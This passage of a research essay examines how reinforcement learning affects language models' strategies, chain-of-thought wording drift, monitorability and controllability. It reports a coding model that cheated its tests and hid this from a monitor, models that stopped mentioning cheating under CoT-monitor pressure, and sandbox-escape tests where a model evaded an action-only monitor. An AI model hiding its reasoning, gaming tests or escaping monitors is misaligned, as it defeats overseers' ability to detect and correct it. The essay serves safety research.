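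Reward also treats strategies differently from wording. In the earlier example, a model chose between two phrases that led to right answers equally often. If option A succeeds with probability s_A and option B with probability s_B, the expected change in the log-odds of A is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(s_A-s_B)$$

where p is the probability that the model chooses A. For two equally good phrasings this is zero, so chance and accidental associations can move the wording a long way. But a model usually carries out an unfamiliar strategy badly at first. If the new strategy succeeds 10 percent of the time and the familiar one 60 percent, the expression is negative, and training tends to remove the new strategy before the model can get good at it.

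Once the new strategy works better than the old one, the same formula steadily makes it more likely. Odd wording usually lacks this advantage. A model's wording could therefore drift far while its strategies stayed the same, or the model could learn a new strategy and describe it in plain English.

### Do trained models solve problems that base models can't?

Researchers have tested for new strategies directly, mostly by giving a model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model (the model before this training) should match the trained model's pass@k when k is large.

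Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on math, coding and visual reasoning. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

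Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt per problem but lower it with many. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10 to 90 percent but lowers it on another from 1 percent to zero. With one attempt at each, the average rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96 percent for the base model and 50 percent for the trained model.

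Yue's team read the base model's reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems, so the model wasn't just guessing. For two competition problems, they also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions probabilities similar to those of its own more typical solutions, so neither the wording nor the strategy had moved far in this small sample. This fits the finding in RL's Razor that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to end up near where they started.

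Neither sampling more solutions nor adding a KL penalty changed the overall result. Sampling 32 solutions per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left one-attempt accuracy about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of solvable problems.

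The usual counterexample is ProRL, NVIDIA's method for unusually long training runs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL as extending what a model could solve on letter puzzles where its base model did poorly. But ProRL periodically updates its reference model, which can make a strategy much easier to learn in stages. Suppose each of the three stages earns a full reward of 1 on its own class of problems. With a fixed reference, committing to the complete strategy incurs a penalty of 20.7β. If the reference moves after each stage, the penalty for any single stage is at most 6.9β. ProRL's result therefore supports the claim that long training can extend a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that training can overcome a penalty that stays tied to the pretrained model.

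Neither side has tested strategies as rare as 10⁻⁹. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts in a test 77 percent of the time, yet ordinary training could still easily discover the solution. Yue and colleagues also note that with an astronomically large number of samples, even random tokens would include a correct solution. Saying that a base model "could already" solve a problem is therefore informative only if the number of attempts is given and realistic.

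### Where the rewarded stages come from

Sun's team demonstrated a staged path on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about factories that sort robots by their colored tape. The model had to write its solutions in a programming syntax invented for the study, so it could not have seen examples in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

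Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no progress. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. When they used that stage as a warm-up before switching to the pass-or-fail reward, the model solved less than 1 percent of the problems for about 450 more steps, then suddenly improved to nearly 100 percent. At 768 programs per step, it wrote about 350,000 programs during that plateau.

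This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen, but it doesn't establish how rare the solution was at the start. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average success rate as high as about one in 4,000. The failure of pass-or-fail training suggests that the true rate was lower, but we can't tell whether it was one in a hundred thousand or one in a trillion.

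Models trained on related programming tasks could apply the new skill to harder versions and some new combinations, but they still failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that in math, too, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on familiar kinds of problems, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

Sun's team designed the warm-up, but training on a mixture of easy and hard problems can proceed in stages without anyone planning them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* for a small Transformer that has to combine steps it already knows. Progress on one level of difficulty makes the next learnable if it is only moderately harder, but if the gap is large, training stalls for a long time before the next level improves.

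Their experiments with Qwen models on multiplication, which used no KL penalty, followed the same pattern. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 steps. When the training data mixed number lengths with small gaps between them, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the next shorter one. With large gaps, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. These results matter for the argument from drift because broad training sets contain many small increases in difficulty like these. However, multiplying longer numbers mostly means extending a known method, so the experiment is weaker evidence about entirely new methods.

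Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range improved one-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard.

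They also tested whether the models could transfer a skill to a new kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed to produce this transfer when the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1 percent, which was still about 100 million tokens.

A teacher can supply the missing stage instead. In each of three rounds, Cai's team gave models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what they could solve in 256 attempts, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The strategies may have been new to the models, but the models learned them through supervised training on the teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't show that training on reward alone would have produced them.

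Tool use might offer more room for discovery, because a model can learn from each action before it chooses the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 and the base model solved 77. Supervised training on the same questions lowered the base model's number to 73.

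Zhai's team concludes that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, but the net gain of four questions is small. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. On 100 math problems not used in training, it gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much these counts vary by chance. The team also attributes the improvement to greater use of strategies that the base model already had, especially better ways of using what it retrieved.

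### Choosing a method, improving it and combining skills

The effect of training on a strategy is easier to see when researchers control which strategies a model starts with. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) did this with arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols. In "evaluation" problems, the task is to compute the result of a series of operations on a given starting number. In "inversion" problems, it is to find the starting number from the result. The researchers first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture of both. They then trained it on longer problems with a reward for correct answers.

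| Methods in the worked solutions | Evaluation problems, before → after reinforcement learning | Inversion problems, before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that knew both methods quickly learned which one to use for each type of problem, then got better at using them. The models that knew only one method improved only on the type of problem that method suited. On the other type, their accuracy stayed around 11 percent, barely above the 9 percent expected from guessing among 11 possible answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any run.

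These results don't show that the KL penalty prevented a discovery, because the number of solutions sampled limited the models more than the penalty did. With β at 0.05, the formula in the first section implies that a strategy that gains a full reward of 1 could overcome the penalty even if its prior probability were about one in 100 million. But each run sampled at most about 256,000 solutions, so it would probably never have included a method with a probability of one in a million.

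Combining known skills is an easier test because the model already has all the parts, but the results still conflict. Krishnamurthy's models learned to solve chains of three to five small problems if the worked solutions included chains of two, but made no progress otherwise. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that rewarding skills separately is not enough to teach a model to combine them, and that the model needs to train on the combined tasks. However, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after supervised training substantially improved how well models combined operations on strings of characters.

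The starting success rate may explain much of the disagreement. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model had to apply four string operations in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, it never reached 3 percent accuracy. Another copy reached about 40 percent after training on supervised examples of combined operations. Reinforcement learning then raised that copy to about 50 percent, with half as much training as the first model had received. On an easier set of operations, accuracy was 48 percent after the supervised examples and 61 percent after reinforcement learning.

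These experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it could do in a few hundred attempts, provided the model earns reward often enough along the way to learn from it. Odd wording in a model's reasoning doesn't show whether that condition was met. To find out, researchers would have to examine the tasks, the rewards and how often the model succeeded at each stage.

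### Do the odd words do any work?

Drift would be better evidence of new strategies if the odd words were part of those strategies. Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift is a side effect of discovery implies some such connection. But a word can be useful without being part of a new strategy. When o3 used "scoreboard" to mean a grading system, the word may have helped it think about grading, but it could also have done so in plain English.

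*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that models trained on outcome rewards may not use their written reasoning at all. Nor did these rewards reliably make the reasoning clear enough for a verifier to derive a single answer from it. A small amount of supervised training beforehand could fix both problems, as could extra rewards for reasoning that is clear and that the model uses. Adding those rewards achieved the same accuracy as the outcome reward alone. The study tested reasoning text in general rather than drifted words, so it doesn't show whether "marinade" served any purpose in o3's reasoning.

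*Vestigial reasoning in RL* presents the main alternative, that odd words are useless leftovers of credit assignment, the process by which training attributes reward to parts of an output. A middle position is that the words carry no meaning but the model has come to rely on their presence, for example because each extra token gives the network another round of computation, whatever the token is. If so, removing the words would reduce accuracy a little. This is hard to test, since a model may also do worse because the edited text is unlike anything it normally writes.

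A better-controlled experiment could compare three edits to the same chains of thought: deleting the odd words, deleting the same number of ordinary filler words, and replacing the odd words with plain equivalents. If the odd words carry content, deleting them should reduce accuracy more than deleting filler, and the plain equivalents should restore most of the lost accuracy. If the odd words help only by adding tokens, any harmless replacement should work about as well.

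Odd language that is also useful may be hard to find. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a small model rewarded for unreadable reasoning and correct answers never found reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. A larger model might, but the result again illustrates that drifting into strange text is different from finding strange text that works.

### What would show that goals had changed?

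The experiments on strategies measure whether models can solve problems. They don't show whether training changed a model's goals, because a model can learn a new way to solve a problem without its goals changing.

Goals are more like wording than strategies are, in that a goal can change without changing the reward. Suppose a coding model could be trying either to help its user or to pass the tests, and both goals lead to the same actions throughout training. They then earn the same reward, so by the formula above the expected push between them is zero. The reward doesn't keep the original goal in place, just as it doesn't keep the reasoning in plain English. This is a better argument for expecting goals to drift than how strange o3's reasoning looks.

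Goals may not drift as easily as words. A single odd word can spread by itself, but a goal has to influence choices consistently across many situations. Unrelated accidental changes might therefore make a model less consistent without giving it a new goal. Nobody has measured whether a new goal or a loss of consistency is more likely, and the answer may depend on how training on one task changes behavior on others.

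To detect a new goal, researchers would first need situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions, such as a task where the coding model can pass the tests by deleting a feature the user needs. Deleting it once could be a mistake or a habit from training. The evidence for a new goal would be stronger if the model kept putting the test score ahead of the user's needs in unfamiliar settings, even when that took extra effort and the model had clearly understood what the user wanted.

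Researchers would also need to run the same tests on the model before reinforcement learning. Human writing includes many liars, misers and rogue machines, so even a harmful goal may come from the pretrained prior. If Anthropic's persona account is right, training might only have made one of those characters more prominent. Even if the behavior never appeared in 1,000 runs of the earlier model, its rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which reinforcement learning could easily amplify. Asking the earlier model to play different characters would give a better idea of what it already contained.

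Finally, researchers would need to show that the reward caused the change. They could train several copies of the model on the same tasks with different rewards, then check whether the copies' goals differed as expected from those rewards. If the same goal appeared under every reward, it probably came from pretraining or from supervised examples.

A change in vocabulary may give researchers a reason to run these tests, as o3's new words for graders did, but it can't replace them. While o3's language drifted, its rate of misaligned actions in the survey test showed no significant net change.

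## What should we expect of long training runs at the frontier?

Outsiders can't watch a frontier training run, and companies publish little about it, so a forecast has to start from an explanation of the smaller cases. People who study model reasoning disagree about that explanation. Schoen thinks wording drifts by default when a model trains on outcome rewards, while nostalgebraist and 1a3orn put more weight on the text a model starts from. Results from 2026 suggest another possibility, that strong models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, we would learn less from the text they do write, even though it could stay readable.

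### If drift is the default

If drift is the default and a developer rewards only correct answers, with no anchor, the model's text should keep moving away from ordinary language throughout the run, though probably at a falling rate. In the random-walk example earlier, the typical displacement grew with the square root of the number of samples, so a run ten times as long would shift the log-odds of each wording choice about 3.2 times as far. Chance associations also push the wording less once the model has settled on a method. If drift instead grew in proportion to training compute, that would suggest another cause, such as odd text earning more reward.

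Harder tasks may not cause as much drift as supporters of this view expect. With the basic algorithm, the typical random step is proportional to √(s(1−s)), where s is the success rate. The square root is 0.5 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 1 percent of the time, so the same number of samples moves the wording only a fifth as far on the harder task. GRPO removes most of this difference because it divides by the standard deviation within each group of attempts. But a group contributes nothing if every attempt fails, which happens to 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts at a 1 percent success rate.

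So very hard tasks should cause little drift at first, but they could cause a lot later, because a model needs many more updates to learn them. The test proposed earlier, on tasks of graded difficulty, should therefore also record how many updates each task took.

Separate runs should also drift in different directions, as copies of two small models did in Sullivan and Koller's experiments. If five runs all adopted the same odd words, the cause would more likely be something the runs share, such as the starting text or a flaw in the score, or the words might help.

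The strongest evidence against this view would be several long, unanchored runs on hard, learnable tasks that all kept to ordinary language. If each run has an 80 percent chance of drifting noticeably, five runs in a row would all keep to ordinary language only about once in 3,000 tries. Researchers would have to check for words whose meanings had changed as well as for gibberish.

Such runs need a reward that puts no pressure, even indirectly, on how the reasoning looks, and that is hard to arrange. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that grading only a model's outputs can still change its reasoning in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Plain wording could spread from answers to reasoning in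 the same ways, so training a commercial model to give answers that please human readers may unintentionally keep its reasoning in plain language, as Greenblatt suspects of Claude.

### If the starting text sets the style

On the other view, a model's final style should depend mainly on the reasoning text it learned from before reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this with four copies of a base model, giving two of them plain reasoning text in midtraining and the other two odd text. Reinforcement learning would then reward one copy in each pair only for correct answers, and the other for plain language as well. If the starting text sets the style, the two copies that started with plain text should end up writing alike, and the copy that started with odd text and got no language reward should keep writing oddly. If the reward matters more, copies with the same reward should end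 up writing alike.

One result described earlier doesn't fit this view well. Without a language reward, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model mixed languages more and more, even though it was first trained on readable examples.

Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability doesn't always improve early in RLVR, and that whether it does depends strongly on the training data. Diverse data and instruction-following data were especially important. This supports the general idea that reasoning style follows data. But the data were the tasks used during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that midtraining fixes the style in advance.

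Both views could be right, because developers train new models on text from old ones. Suppose each run only doubles the odds of some odd usage, and the next model learns from the last one's text. After five generations the odds are 32 times what they were, so a usage that appeared in one passage in 10,000 now appears in about one in 300. Anyone who compared each model before and after its own reinforcement learning would see only a small change and might conclude that the pretraining text explained nearly everything. Researchers would have to compare a model with those from several generations earlier, or with human text, to detect the accumulation.

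### If models write less of their reasoning down

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and it can do some reasoning within that computation without writing it out. Researchers measure this unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and seeing how hard a problem it can solve.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with math problems and measured their difficulty by how long a strong student in math competitions would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best previous model had reached about 6 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that when AISI first tested Astra, it warned that the estimate might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

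The ability to reason without writing out steps seems to come largely from better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability is stronger in models whose base models have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. draganover's blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence for the same relationship. A plausible explanation is that human text often skips steps, so a model that predicts the next word of a proof or an argument very well has to work out some of those steps internally.

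Architecture also matters. Astra uses recurrent depth, in which the network passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. OpenAI believes this has had little effect on monitorability so far, because Astra uses only a small amount of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more skeptical and argues that the decline in monitorability is too large for the general trend in capability to explain.

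If this trend continues, visible reasoning could remain in good English while a growing part of the work happens outside it. This could reduce or increase language drift. A shorter chain of thought has fewer places for odd words to appear. But if the answer barely depends on the text, a garbled sentence no longer hurts the model's performance, which removes one of the few natural checks on its wording.

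Written reasoning doesn't necessarily become less important as unwritten reasoning improves, though. Suppose an older model could solve six-minute problems without writing out its reasoning and one-hour problems with it, while a newer model can solve 40-minute problems without writing and eight-hour problems with it. The limit without writing has grown almost sevenfold, but it has fallen from a tenth of the limit with writing to a twelfth. On the hardest tasks, the newer model depends on its chain of thought at least as much as the older one did.

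A better test would be to give old and new models tasks that are equally hard relative to each model's limit, then delete or replace parts of their reasoning. If accuracy fell just as much in the newer models, that would count against the idea that visible text is becoming less important. Evidence that models had stopped getting better at solving new problems without written reasoning would also count against it.

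### What happens to monitorability as training grows?

Researchers have measured several properties of chains of thought as models and training runs grow, but not language drift. The most common measure is monitorability, which AISI defines in its *Technical primer* (2026) broadly enough to cover a model's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning. Legible text can still be hard to monitor, as noted earlier, and an automated monitor may have no trouble with text that people find strange.

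The most reassuring result comes from a paper OpenAI announced in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested how well one model could detect particular properties of another model's behavior by reading its reasoning. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in OpenAI's largest runs at the time. If long training on outcomes had been making frontier reasoning incomprehensible, the monitors should have had more trouble. Mild semantic drift could still have gone unnoticed, because a monitor can often infer what an odd word means from the sentences around it.

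Monitoring frontier models had become harder by the end of 2026, in Astra's case partly because its chains of thought were shorter than those of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

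In one of AISI's tests, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor was given only their actions and no reasoning text. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of the trials, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result suggests that developers can't simply stop reading chains of thought and watch what models do instead, though it isn't evidence about whether language drifts.

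### Why did training lower control in one study and raise it in another?

Another measure is controllability, or how well a model can change its chain of thought on request. In a typical test, the model has to solve a science problem without using a certain word in its reasoning, or reason entirely in lowercase. Safety researchers want low scores, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out either.

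In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent at following instructions about their reasoning. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction and then kept breaking it. Reinforcement learning seemed to reduce control. Over one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the score fell more than tenfold. But in November, OpenAI reported that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control.

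The results are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards. The OLMo run trained a base model on math and rewarded right answers whether or not the model could avoid a word in its reasoning, so nothing in the run encouraged this kind of control. Frontier companies train models on far more kinds of task, many of which reward following detailed instructions, and that skill could carry over to the reasoning.

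A little training may be enough to give models more control over their reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions, and their average control on a different set of tests rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. One model had written that it should reason in French and then failed to, but it succeeded after this training. Nishimura-Gasparian suspects the models already had the ability and the examples only brought it out. Control scores had also risen from 2.6 percent in GPT-5 to 15.4 percent in GPT-5.2, and according to Nishimura-Gasparian, OpenAI didn't seem sure why.

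Length provides another part of the explanation. To pass, a model has to follow the instruction all the way through, and a longer chain of thought has more room for a slip. If slips are independent and equally likely at every token, the chance of getting through n tokens is

$$P(\text{no slip})=(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}$$

where q is the chance of a slip at each token. A model that passes 10 percent of the time and then starts writing twice as much will pass only 1 percent of the time. So a tenfold fall like OLMo's needs no loss of control at each token if training also doubled the length of the reasoning. OpenAI did find that the same models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and AISI found that even recent models struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

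Length can't explain Astra's improvement, because OpenAI also compared chains of thought of similar length:

| Model | Control, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | Implied rate of slips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | One in about 250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | One in about 550 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | One in about 2,000 tokens |

The last column applies the formula to a 1,000-token chain of thought. Astra's score is 36 times GPT-5.5's, but Astra slips only about one-eighth as often. At that rate, Astra would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 10,000 tokens without a slip, although real slips probably aren't independent.

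These results are weak evidence about drift in either direction. Models that write ordinary English also fail these tests, so low control doesn't mean that a model's language has drifted. Nor does high control rule out drift, though it might help with it, because a developer could ask the model to use words in their usual senses and expect it to comply. The same ability would help a model hide its reasoning, so few safety researchers would welcome it. OpenAI itself calls control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, and they are even worse proxies for how close a model's text is to human language.

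### What does it cost to keep reasoning legible?

Developers can partly control how far a model's text drifts by adding an anchor, but the anchor can reduce the gains from training. In published tests, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to about half.

The high figure comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them. They then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. They rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier accepted, correct ones in some rounds and wrong ones in others. After several rounds, people could more accurately judge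 the solutions the prover wrote when rewarded for correct ones. But the prover's accuracy on the problems rose only about half as much as it did with the reward for correct answers alone.

By contrast, DeepSeek's language reward and the rewards for clear reasoning in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reduced performance little or not at all. How much the developer asks for probably explains much of the difference. A model can keep its reasoning in one language by changing a few words, but it may need extra steps or a simpler method to write a solution that a much weaker reader can check.

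An October 2026 proposal tries to reduce the cost by repairing the reasoning after the main training is over. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each prompt x they sample n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o, and give each pair the reward

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

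where |o| is the length of the output. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others. Say there are two samples, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the model wrote the same vague text both times, the reward would be zero.

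But a private code can earn just as much reward. If a model always wrote "left" before going right, its reasoning would predict its actions perfectly and still mislead anyone who read it. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, relative to the model they started with. This discourages giving words new meanings but doesn't restore the old ones. If "scoreboard" already meant a grading system when this stage began, the penalty would help to preserve that usage.

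They first tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B, after training it to write less. A judge model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 on completeness and clarity combined. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, shortening the reasoning lowered this score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56.3 percent of the loss and kept 80.2 percent of the token savings. For example, if the first stage had cut a chain of thought from 10,000 tokens to 5,000, the new training would bring it back up to about 6,000. On competition math, the method recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss and kept 72.5 percent of the savings. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on the two question sets outside the training domain.

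In another test, they started with a small coding model that had learned to cheat on its tests and hide this from a monitor, which caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the repair, the monitor caught 37.4 percent, with false alarms on 3.9 percent of honest solutions. Without the penalty for changed meanings, it caught 54.5 percent, but false alarms rose to 20.1 percent. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the catch rate to only 3.9 percent, so the extra length explains little of the gain.

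These experiments mostly repair reasoning that has become incomplete or deceptive, and nobody has yet tried the method on a model whose words have changed meaning. The proposal is still the closest thing to a way of anchoring a model late in training without constraining the model while it learns.

### Why a developer might go without an anchor

Dropping the KL penalty has advantages. The penalty requires a second copy of the model to score every token, which takes memory and computing power. It also discourages the large changes that some developers think long reasoning needs. Letting reasoning become terse saves money whenever someone uses the model, even if the text is harder to follow.

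Safety is also an argument against some anchors. In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, the reward included a monitor's assessment of the model's reasoning. The model became more capable and better behaved with light training, but after heavier training it still cheated and no longer mentioned this in its reasoning. The paper suggests that developers may need to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the benefits of training on the reasoning so that it stays honest. OpenAI has since committed to not directly optimizing the chains of thought of its frontier models.

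That commitment makes drift harder to prevent, since rewarding legible reasoning also puts training pressure on the reasoning. Rewarding a simple count of words in the right language carries little risk of teaching a model to hide its intentions, but a grader that scores overall clarity is riskier because it may also give higher scores to reasoning that sounds innocent. To avoid this trade-off, developers could control the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning and put no pressure on its reasoning afterwards, but that works only if the model's style lasts through the run.

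Competition may make developers less willing to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has warned of a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki also co-wrote a 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to report this information to its AI Office. These reports would help with forecasting if they also included samples of reasoning from several points in a training run, so that outsiders could look for changes in vocabulary directly.

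### Why none of this is a forecast about goals

These predictions concern how a model writes, or how much of its reasoning it writes down. Even if the default view were right in every detail and each long run produced its own strange vocabulary, we would still need the separate tests of goals described in the previous section. A readable chain of thought after a very long run also wouldn't show that the model's goals were still the ones its developer wanted.

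Tests of control don't fill this gap. OpenAI's tests measure whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning, and the company acknowledges that the ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals on their own.

Declining monitorability makes it harder to learn about a model's goals. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks, and the share that monitors catch falls from 80 to 40 percent. The developer will record four cases instead of eight, and the model will look better behaved although its behavior hasn't changed. So a fall in recorded incidents is weak evidence about goals unless the developer shows that its monitors still work as well as before.

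We also can't forecast from this evidence how much drift a given amount of training will cause. That would require measurements of the same kind of model, with the same anchor, at several scales of reinforcement learning. Until someone publishes them, we can only say which observations would favor one explanation over another.

### Predictions and how to test them

| Prediction | View it comes from | Present evidence | Deciding observation |
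|---|---|---|---|
| Without an anchor, wording keeps drifting throughout a long run | Drift is the default | o3 used several words in new ways as capability training went on | Saved versions from a long unanchored run, compared on the same subjects. Stable meanings would count against it |
| Drift is greater on harder tasks that the model manages to learn | Drift is the default | Three small models on one data set, with mixed results | One base model trained on tasks of graded difficulty. Equal drift after equal numbers of updates would suggest that run length matters, not difficulty |
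| Separate runs drift in different directions | Drift is the default | Copies of two small models followed each other's reasoning less well than supervised copies did | Several runs from one base model. The same odd words in every run would point to a shared cause |
| The final style follows the midtraining text | The starting text sets the style | OpenAI's models share odd words, possibly by inheritance | Different midtraining text with the same reward. Similar final styles would count against it |
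| A plain style survives a long run without an anchor | The starting text sets the style | DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model began to mix languages despite a readable start | Long runs from a plain start, with and without a language reward. Drift only in the run without the reward would count against it |
| Models solve harder and harder problems without writing | Reasoning is becoming unwritten | The limit rose from about 6 to 40 student-minutes, with possible contamination | New models on unpublished problems. A stall while pretraining keeps improving would count against it |
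| Visible reasoning stays readable but contributes less to answers | Reasoning is becoming unwritten | Astra writes less, but there is no comparison at matched difficulty | Deleting reasoning from old and new models on tasks equally close to their limits. An equal loss of accuracy would count against it |
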